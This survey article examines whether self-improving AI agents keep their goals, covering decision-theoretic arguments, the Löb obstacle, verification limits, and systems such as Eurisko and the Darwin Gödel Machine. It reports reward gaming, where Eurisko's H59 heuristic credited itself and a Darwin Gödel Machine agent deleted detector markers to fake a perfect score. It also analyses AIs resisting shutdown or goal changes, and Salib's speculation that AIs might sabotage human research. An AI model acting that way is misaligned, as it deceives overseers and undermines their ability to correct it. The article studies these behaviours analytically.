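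*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a case in which an agent gives up its goal entirely. A more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. It orders the captive to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive obeys because doing so leads to more paperclips.

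The captive has to trust the promise, because once it has changed its goal, neither machine will care about the heap of paperclips. But even a small chance of that many paperclips is better than almost none, so the captive does not need to trust the captor very much.

According to Häggström, the example works if the agent follows either of the two classical decision theories. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act that will cause the best results, while one following evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news. The example seems to fail under the newer and more controversial functional decision theory. An agent that follows it uses the decision rule that would turn out best, given that others may predict the rule. It might refuse the ultimatum because nobody gains by threatening an agent that always refuses. Such an agent would also have less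 need to write a dislike of blackmail into its goals.

An agent that changes its goals to please others may end up with goals far from its original ones, even if each change looks good at the time. In one of Miller and colleagues' stories, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and to make it binding, each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

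Suppose the war would leave 60 of each product, while joining would yield 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 60 and joining scores 150 under the shared goal, so the former paperclip maximizer joins. War would have scored 60 and joining zero under its original goal. It judged both changes by the goal it had at the time, as Omohundro expected, and it now works against what it first wanted. Miller and colleagues suggested that it should have included a clause in the first change forbidding any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. But its partner would then have had less reason to trust it.

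They took this line of thought furthest in a scenario where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources and a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each AI gains by giving a little more weight to goals that make it a good ally or a poor target. Unless the AIs agree on a limit, those that survive will have given up nearly all their other goals. The scenario is speculative, and part of the change comes from selection rather than motive, because the AIs that keep their goals die out. At the other extreme, an AI far more powerful than everyone around it has little reason to change its goals to please others.

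### Could an agent recognize a better goal?

Häggström was replying to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligence could reason about ethics and would revise a destructive goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had similarly asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is worthier. Häggström answered with a version of Hume's dilemma, arguing that if the maximizer switched for that reason, its real goal must have been to maximize paperclips only until something worthier came along.

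Häggström later conceded that his answer was partly circular, because it presupposes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal such as maximizing paperclips, which is part of what he was defending. He said the answer would fail only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubted that all three were true but thought the possibility deserved a probability above zero.

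If the combination were true, the young Yudkowsky would have been right to expect superintelligences to find their goals by reasoning. An agent that fit the realistic formula could not then exist for long at high intelligence unless its goal already matched the moral truth.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raised a different objection that does not depend on there being moral truths. They distinguished means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, because they want their arguments to cover agents with any goal. Southan and colleagues argued that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has,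 because it no longer has the goal by the time the means are missing.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, and she does no painting. On Southan and colleagues' view, she was not irrational on either day.

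The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply, which they called the delay objection. They agreed that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without the means to achieve your goal later. If the shops were about to close and Marian failed to buy the second day's paint, she would be making a mistake on the first day. But they made an exception for cases where what the agent will lack is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at anything it is still trying to do.

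The critic held that people are irrational because they neglect a necessary means, not because they fail at a current goal. On this view, Marian makes the same mistake whether she fails to buy paint or fails to press the button. This seems the better account if her goal is that the wall should be blue, because that goal concerns the wall, which stays unpainted in both cases. The exception is more plausible for a goal such as painting for as long as she feels like it, but an agent with that goal loses nothing by stopping.

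Southan suggested in the discussion that an agent might use its present goal to evaluate the future but treat failures as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal. One way to formalize this is to count only the steps at which the agent still has the goal. The chess agent would then score 6 for keeping its goal and 0.6 for dropping it after this step, so it would keep it. But if its designers had scored each step by how far it fell short of a perfect 1, each 0.6 would become −0.4. The agent would then score −4 for keeping the goal and −0.4 for dropping it, so it would drop it. Subtracting 1 from every step's score makes no difference to a realistic agent's choices, but it would reverse this agent's decision. This is an odd way to treat goals, although means-rationality alone may not rule it out.

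Other participants thought the objection applied only to extremely shortsighted agents. If the realistic chess agent cared only about the present step (γ = 0), it would score 0.6 whether or not it kept its goal. Even with γ at 0.01, it would prefer to keep the goal, by about 0.606 to 0.601. Southan rejected this reading, saying that the argument concerned what rationality requires of any agent and did not depend on a particular utility function.

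He also accepted that keeping a goal can be perfectly rational, since keeping it usually helps an agent achieve it. He claimed only that abandoning it is not irrational, and the paper makes no prediction about what AIs will do. The objection therefore does not contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem. If it succeeds, it shows that an agent can be fully rational about means without being a realistic agent in their sense.

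The objection also weakens the murder pill as evidence. As Southan noted, someone who believes that murder is wrong may refuse the pill on moral grounds. People also have a reason to refuse a change of goals that would make their lives worse. An argument meant to cover every possible agent cannot rely on either reason, because some agents may have no moral beliefs or no well-being to protect.

One participant gave a different reason to expect AIs to protect their goals, arguing that people roughly do so, that current AIs seem to do so a little, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it depends on future AIs resembling minds we already know. Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold even for an utterly alien mind.

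### From "useful for most goals" to "likely"

Convergent instrumental goals are widely useful, and Bostrom inferred from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticized this inference for self-preservation. An agent may have many final goals, and something that helps with one may hinder another. For example, an agent might value both its work and people's wishes. If people wanted to turn it off, avoiding shutdown might let it do more work but would go against their wishes. Predicting what such an agent is likely to do requires knowing its goals and how much weight each one has.

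The same criticism applies to goal preservation. Suppose a chess program expects to win 5,000 more games and also values following its programmers' wishes about its goals. They ask it to switch its goal to checkers. It will agree if it values complying as much as 6,000 wins, but resist if it values complying as much as only 4,000. The usefulness of keeping a goal does not determine which kind of program people will build.

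However, the criticism weakens the case for goal preservation less than the case for self-preservation. Both programs evaluate the request using their whole current utility function, so the realistic formula describes both correctly. Thorstad's argument shows only that we can't predict that a particular goal will survive when we know nothing about the agent's other goals.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to ask what we can predict about agents with randomly selected desires. He found that instrumental rationality biases them toward preserving their desires. This bias supports part of Bostrom's claim, but it is weaker than a prediction that almost every agent will protect its goals. Developers also do not select goals at random, so the result may be a poor guide to the AIs they build.

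*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* identifies another gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom wrote of increasing the chances that the goal will be realized. That is clear enough for a goal that an agent either achieves or does not, such as winning a single game. It is less clear for an agent that cares about how many games it wins, or that has several goals it can satisfy to different degrees.

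### The conditional claim

These objections do not refute a claim about one particular kind of agent. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states that if an agent cares only about maximizing its utility function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, it will never choose the action. "Never" is too strong, given the blackmail and ultimatum cases. More accurately, an agent has reason to reject a change to its terminal goals if it judges the change by its present goals, cares about the future, and foresees that the change would make it achieve less of what it now wants.

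An agent has reason to change its goals if the change itself brings a large enough benefit by its current goals. The agent may want to have different goals, it may save resources by deleting part of a goal, or other agents may treat it better after the change. If a goal turns out to be complete or meaningless, the agent no longer has reason to protect it. A given machine may not be an agent of this kind, since a hedonistic or ignorant one could be just as capable of rewriting its code.

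The claim that an agent has reason to keep its goals applies to whatever the agent uses to judge a change, which may not be the goal written in its memory. For example, a chess program that treats its definition of winning as a description that could be wrong can accept corrections to it. But the program would have reason to refuse a rewrite that made it treat the definition as correct regardless of its content.

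## Whether goals can survive repeated self-rewriting

A chess program can reject a rewrite that would damage its goal only if it can predict what the rewrite would do. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agent could predict this. A program about to install a smarter version of itself usually can't, because if it could already work out all of the new version's moves, it wouldn't need the new version. So it may lose its goal even if it tries to reject rewrites that would damage that goal.

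In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how one version of an agent could justify trusting the next. They wanted this trust to rest on general facts about the successor, such as how it chooses its actions, because the older version cannot predict each action. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor. Their agents act only when they can prove that an action meets a specified condition, such as achieving a goal, and this requirement leads to a difficulty in logic.

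### The Löb obstacle

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind the difficulty in 1955. Let T be a proof system that can reason about its own proofs, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true, so it expresses trust in T about φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot trust itself in this way about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

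Suppose a chess program, A, approves changes to itself by proof in T. It is considering a faster successor, B, which also uses T. B makes a move m only after finding a proof in T that m wins. Call that claim W(m). To approve B, A must show that any move B might make will win, so for every m it needs

□W(m) → W(m)

If m is a losing move and T is reliable, T cannot prove W(m). By Löb's theorem, T then cannot prove the formula above either, although the formula is true. A could approve B's moves one at a time by finding the proofs itself, but then A would be doing B's work.

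The theorem's own proof relies on a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Logicians can construct ψ so that T proves it equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ. It can check its own proofs, so it proves □ψ as well, and from these two it gets φ. T can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
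2. Combining that with the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

B might pursue exactly the same goal as A and never make a mistake, but the obstacle prevents A from proving this by its own standard. A must therefore either stop improving or accept B on weaker grounds.

### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

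One option is for each version to use a weaker proof system than the last, but a seed AI would then become less able to justify its rewrites as it improved in other ways. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's finding that an agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. Suppose the first version has a basic system plus 100 layers, each of which adds the assumption that everything below it is reliable. It can trust a successor with 99 layers, which can trust one with 98. After 100 rewrites the layers are gone, and the last version cannot approve any successor that uses the same system.

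Another option limits what the machine may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act. It would find proofs for the original agent, which would still decide what to do. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* suggests a similar "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm beneath an AI that may otherwise become very powerful. But the machine can never improve the protected part, so it gives up some of the freedom that defines a seed AI.

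An agent could also use a different logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones that underlie most models of agents in game theory, become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem. Löb's theorem follows from self-reference and a few ordinary rules about proof, so any logic that avoids the theorem has to restrict at least one of these. An agent that used such a logic would lack some familiar way of reasoning about itself.

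*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments and revises its estimates as it finds new arguments. Such a program might trust its own future estimates, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it, but nobody yet understands clearly how it would work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. An AI that accepts this standard can keep improving, but without any claim that its rewrites are the best possible.

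It is also doubtful that proof deserves its special status. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that an agent must assume arbitrary prior probabilities about its environment and the reliability of its memory, so its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is weaker for proofs about the agent's own code, because that code runs on hardware designed to be predictable.

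### Trust between expected-utility agents

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this in *Understanding Trust* to sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

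In the simpler version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues assumed that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it is built. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then another that is just as good and produces the same outward behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance does not have to trust anybody.

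An agent that chooses one action at a time has to rely on its other choices, which it may have good reason to distrust. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability p, then red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it chooses red whenever p is above two thirds. An agent that does this both times gets $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by turning itself into an agent that chooses a whole plan at once.

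Demski and colleagues assumed there were no such traps and proved that the one-step agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof needs several other strong conditions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't lead to further modifications, which excludes most of what a seed AI would do. The agent must also value a future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice was. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

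*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the last condition. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most 0.01, a self-modification can look better to it by at most 0.01. This apparent advantage disappears only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns, which the notes do not establish.

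### What an automatic check can promise

Agents built from language models often pass proposed changes through an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, which must accept or reject each one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof builds a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

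The result applies to any score that depends only on how a program behaves, provided some programs score higher than others, so it also applies to a score for faithfulness to a goal. A cautious agent can still avoid bad changes by using a gate that rejects every change. A gate that accepts only a few well-understood kinds of change might be both safe and useful, though it will reject some improvements.

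Moser and colleagues showed that a gate can avoid the impossibility if it runs each program for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals. It can then find an improvement, as measured by this limited test, whenever there is one among the proposals. But they also constructed a chain of updates in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. Suppose a chess program tests itself only on games of up to 60 moves, although half its real games are longer. If each update raises its success rate in short games by one percentage point and lowers it in long games by two, ten updates raise its test score by ten points but lower its overall success rate by five.

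A system that rewrites itself may also change the mechanism that selects its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that any guarantee established for the old mechanism must then be checked again. The survey cites studies in which alignment-related results shifted over a short series of updates, and treats longer series as an open question.

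### Small mistakes that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines whether Everitt and colleagues' theorem still holds when the agent is only nearly rational. It keeps the earlier model, in which the agent chooses at each step how it will act from the next step on. If utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, the agent's expected total discounted utility is at most 1 / (1 − γ).

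They examined four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but be slightly wrong about the utility function, the environment or the discount factor γ. An agent that makes imperfect choices is an ε-optimizer if its expected total utility is never more than ε below the best possible.

If an ε-optimizer can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step t onward, measured by its original utility function, may be as large as

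loss(t) = ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

The reason is that, at the first step, the agent discounts a loss at step t by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹, so it will tolerate a distant loss far larger than ε. Without self-modification, the agent that reaches step t would still be an ε-optimizer and would choose nearly the best action available. But an agent that can rewrite itself may have replaced itself with a much worse one before then.

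With γ = 0.9, an agent can expect a utility of at most 10. The table gives the worst-case losses for ε = 0.01. In the last column, ε is the error in the utility of each step, and the loss is 2ε / (1 − γ).

| Step | Imperfect choices, can rewrite itself | Imperfect choices, cannot rewrite itself | Perfect choices, slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
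| 45 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 67 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

By step 67, the agent in the second column may be losing everything it could have achieved. The agent in the last column starts out worse but does not deteriorate, because it makes only changes that are best according to its slightly wrong utility function. It keeps its goal, including the error. Tětek and colleagues found the same for wrong beliefs about the environment and for too much impatience.

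These are worst cases, and the bound does not predict that a typical agent will decline this fast. The model also makes the agent's situation unusually dangerous, because the agent can make any change to itself at any time, nobody can correct it, and it runs forever. In the model, the agent's errors have a fixed maximum size, whereas real errors might usually be tiny and occasionally large. The model also separates the agent from its environment, so self-modification has no direct effect on the world.

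How much the result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care less about later steps, the total loss by their standards is at most ε. If they introduced the discount only because long-range planning takes too much computation, they will care a great deal about step 67. Tětek and colleagues thought the second case was more likely. They wondered whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself, but noted that its reasoning about this could contain the same errors.

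A machine can also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change would immediately increase its utility. Such an agent might adopt a model so flexible that it fits all past observations but no longer supports reliable conclusions from new ones. If the agent is supposed to learn what its goal should be, this would also end useful corrections.

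### When the agent outgrows its picture of the world

Even a machine that copied its goal perfectly might find that the goal no longer made sense. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to seek a better model of the world and to retain its goals. The physicist Max Tegmark saw a conflict between the two, because an AI with a better model may discover that an old goal is misguided or undefined. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) used the same kind of example as Miller and colleagues, an AI that is supposed to get souls into heaven but learns that souls do not exist.

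Peter de Blanc had called this kind of problem an ontological crisis in 2011, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model recognizes. An agent whose goal refers to the states of its old model cannot plan with a new one until it has translated the goal. In the simplest case, there is a rule f that matches every state s of the new model with one state of the old model, and the agent can use

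U_new(s) = U_old(f(s))

This translation may preserve everything that matters about the goal. If the chess program learns that its opponents are made of atoms, beating an opponent still corresponds to something in its new model.

The translation is harder when the new model makes distinctions that the old one lacked. Suppose the program's goal is to beat as many different opponents as possible, and it has treated each account on a chess website as one opponent. It then discovers that 100 of the accounts it has beaten run the same software, which could count as 100 opponents or only one. Both answers agree with the old goal whenever each account belongs to a different person, so wanting to preserve that goal gives the program no reason to prefer either. Continuing to count accounts is also a choice, because it turns a goal about opponents into a goal about accounts. In the case of the souls,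 f has nothing suitable to match.

Keeping a goal may therefore require reinterpreting it, which makes it harder to tell whether a terminal goal has changed. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the agent would decide this by referring to its programmers' intentions, but an agent without such a standard would have to decide arbitrarily.

Tegmark thought the only goals sure to stay well defined were ones about physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He knew of none that people would want an AI to pursue, since humans are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. But a goal can survive the discoveries an AI actually makes without being immune to every possible one. Winning at chess, for example, is still a well-defined goal after the discovery of quantum mechanics.

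He also compared an AI's programmed goal with human genes. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but they use contraceptives because they feel loyal to their own desires, not to the process that produced them. An AI might likewise come to find its programmed goal banal. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a system will adopt its makers' goal. It is weaker evidence that an agent will abandon a goal of its own, because most people never had the goal of spreading their genes.

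### Salib's argument that an AI would decline to improve

If an AI cannot be sure of keeping its goals through an upgrade, it may refuse the upgrade. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and an AI about to create a more capable successor is in the same position.

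Salib argued that copying a machine's goal into its successor may not preserve the goal, because the copy may refer to the wrong agent. If the first AI wants to maximize the paperclips it makes, a successor with the same code will want to maximize its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal. Having both use a single scoring function, stored in one place, would not be enough either, because an AI may not care about the function that trained it.

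He relied here on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanies what its trainers reward. In one experiment he cited, an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys in a virtual environment where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A paperclip AI might similarly come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the original scoring function, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI could not simply copy over the value it placed on bending, because a trained network stores such a goal across billions of numbers that nobody knows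 how to interpret.

Salib considered two kinds of improvement that need no new training. An AI could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if its goals referred to itself, the copies would again become rivals, and large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended. It could also move to faster hardware, which he accepted was relatively safe for its goals. But this might require a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing, and thinking much faster could also change what the AI valued.

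Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the danger and secure its goals in a successor. If it could secure its goals first, it would have no reason to hold back. Salib thought it would most likely recognize the danger first, since most people can do so, and secure its goals last, since nobody has managed that. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs had any influence over it. He added that if securing goals turned out to be easier than improving capabilities, people would probably solve that problem soon as well.

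The last objection he discussed is that competition might force AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not. He thought they might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them. They might even sabotage human research to prevent more capable rivals from appearing.

Salib's argument depends on goal preservation, since an AI that did not mind losing its goals would have no such reason to refuse. But the same reasoning can also favor taking the risk, as it did for the chess program whose new search code might corrupt its goal. If an upgrade multiplies what the AI can achieve by G, and has a probability c of destroying its goal so that it achieves nothing it now wants, the AI gains on average whenever

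(1 − c) × G > 1

For an AI, an upgrade that doubles its achievements is worth a risk of up to 50 percent, and one that multiplies them by ten, up to 90 percent. The AI may first wait to reduce the risk, as Salib expected, but not indefinitely if that work is slow and the possible gain is large. His argument is strongest for an AI that already achieves most of its goals.

The argument also fits trained neural networks better than the seed AI of the early texts. Salib acknowledged that present methods make a system's goals hard to read, and that this would not be true of every possible AI. Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine would understand its own code and verify its changes, so it might find its goal and preserve it through each rewrite. It would still face the Löb obstacle if it required proof.

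### Drift and design

Some participants in online discussions of seed AI go further and argue that every method of preserving values must eventually fail. They reason that because no mechanism is perfect, small unnoticed changes to a utility function could accumulate like mutations. They add that a less intelligent system cannot verify the goals of a more intelligent one, which may conceal them. As analogies, they note that mammals have not kept the values of fish and that children do not keep all their parents' values. Salib's AI sees the danger and stops, but these participants believe that an AI that goes ahead will lose its goals however hard it tries to keep them.

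A goal could survive any number of imperfect rewrites if the risk of corruption fell quickly enough. If every rewrite carries the same risk, the chance of surviving all of them approaches zero as their number grows. But if the first rewrite has a 1 percent chance of corrupting the goal, and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to less than 2 percent, so the goal has at least a 98 percent chance of surviving them all. Nobody has shown that a real system could reduce its risk so quickly. However, a seed AI that stops when it reaches the limits of its hardware may need only a finite number of rewrites.

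The point about concealment is stronger, but it applies only if the successor already has a different goal to hide. An accident in training could produce one. The comparison with fish is weaker, because fish did not check whether their descendants kept their values.

Even if the pessimists are right, their argument is about what would happen to a seed AI, not what its designers meant it to do. A chess program that drifts from winning games to protecting its queen has not chosen a new terminal goal in any sense that Yudkowsky or Omohundro had in mind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the Löb obstacle because they wanted an agent's goals to last, so their trouble guaranteeing this is not evidence that they intended the goals to change.

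A design can also fail because a goal survives. The seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 1998 was supposed to find its own goals by reasoning. If its programmers had accidentally given it a fixed attachment to chess, and it had protected that attachment through every rewrite, its terminal goal would have survived against their intentions.

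## Who sets the objective in today's self-improving systems

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves have existed since around 1980. The working systems described here keep or discard each change according to a score, rather than proving in advance that the change will serve their goal. Whoever defines the score therefore decides what counts as an improvement, unless the program can also change how it is scored.

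### Eurisko

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, and thought an AI that only matched it would be enough for the first stages of his plan. Lenat, its creator, described how it worked in the journal article *EURISKO* (1983). The program looked for new ideas in fields from number theory to circuit design, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". It stored each heuristic, like any other concept, as a record with labeled slots, including one for a rating from 0 to 1,000 called its Worth. Eurisko could therefore apply its heuristics to one another, write new ones and change their ratings.

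Eurisko once tried to generalize a successful heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the old one. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It treated most of these as probably too broad, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each worked. Two of them became permanent.

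Eurisko could also edit the loop that chose its next task, but Lenat reported that this always led to bugs. It did better with small pieces of its own code. For instance, it learned that one equality test was faster than another and substituted the faster one throughout its code. Most of these substitutions caused errors, but a few were improvements.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It rated weapons such as the energy gun on how useful they were on a ship and, separately, on how useful the concept had been in Eurisko's own reasoning. The energy gun's first rating fell from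 500 to 100 after simulations showed that enough armor made ships immune to it. Its second rating fell from 500 to 400 after some attempts to find analogies with other weapons failed.

Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most players entered about 20 huge ships. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat claimed about 60 percent of the credit. Each morning he had gone through the night's results, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the slots recording each concept's creator at first all contained Lenat's name, but more and more came to contain the name of a heuristic. Eurisko was producing much of its own content,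 although Lenat still chose the game and judged many of the heuristics.

Eurisko was subject to two scores. The game's publishers wrote the outer one, the rules that determined who won a battle. Eurisko could not change those rules, but it was good at finding loopholes in them. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare.

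The inner score was the Worth ratings, and Eurisko could change them. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so valuable. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such tricks were difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have modified any safeguard placed there. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

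H59 corrupted a measure of progress, which is different from giving Eurisko a new terminal goal. The ratings were meant to direct the program's effort toward useful ideas, and H59 made them less reliable for that purpose. A rule that happened to add its own name would gain credit whether or not anything in the program aimed at it, so H59's behavior doesn't show that Eurisko sought high ratings.

Another episode suggests that Eurisko had little of the goal protection that Omohundro later predicted. It wrote a heuristic for removing all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were bad. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko removed under this policy.

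### Programs that evolve against a test

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, separates the score from the code more cleanly. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. Language models propose changes to the marked parts. The evaluator scores each new version, and the system stores promising ones as starting points for further changes. Because the evaluator sits outside the marked code, AlphaEvolve cannot change how programs are scored.

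One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4-by-4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It also sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. This is a form of self-improvement, but people chose which software to improve and made speed the objective.

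The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent that does the rewriting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of past agents. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but any agent in the archive may be picked.
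2. The parent examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive, and the system tests the more promising agents on further tasks.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50 percent of the test tasks, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These were good scores for an openly available agent at the time, but they are far below what current models can do. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and use a model to choose the best.

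Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting itself helped. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, rather than its improved descendants, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so a bad change made the next good one harder to find. The full system beat both. Its improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model it had not used during the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

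The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite only part of what made it work. The language model stayed frozen, and so did the procedure that maintained the archive and chose parents, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. The researchers also chose the objective, which was the score on coding benchmarks. They had a sensible reason for choosing it, since changing one's own code is a coding task, and an agent that gets better at the test should also get better at improving itself.

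A system that cannot change its score may still be able to change the evidence the score is based on. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote into its logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the underlying problem, much as H59 had improved its record without improving its work.

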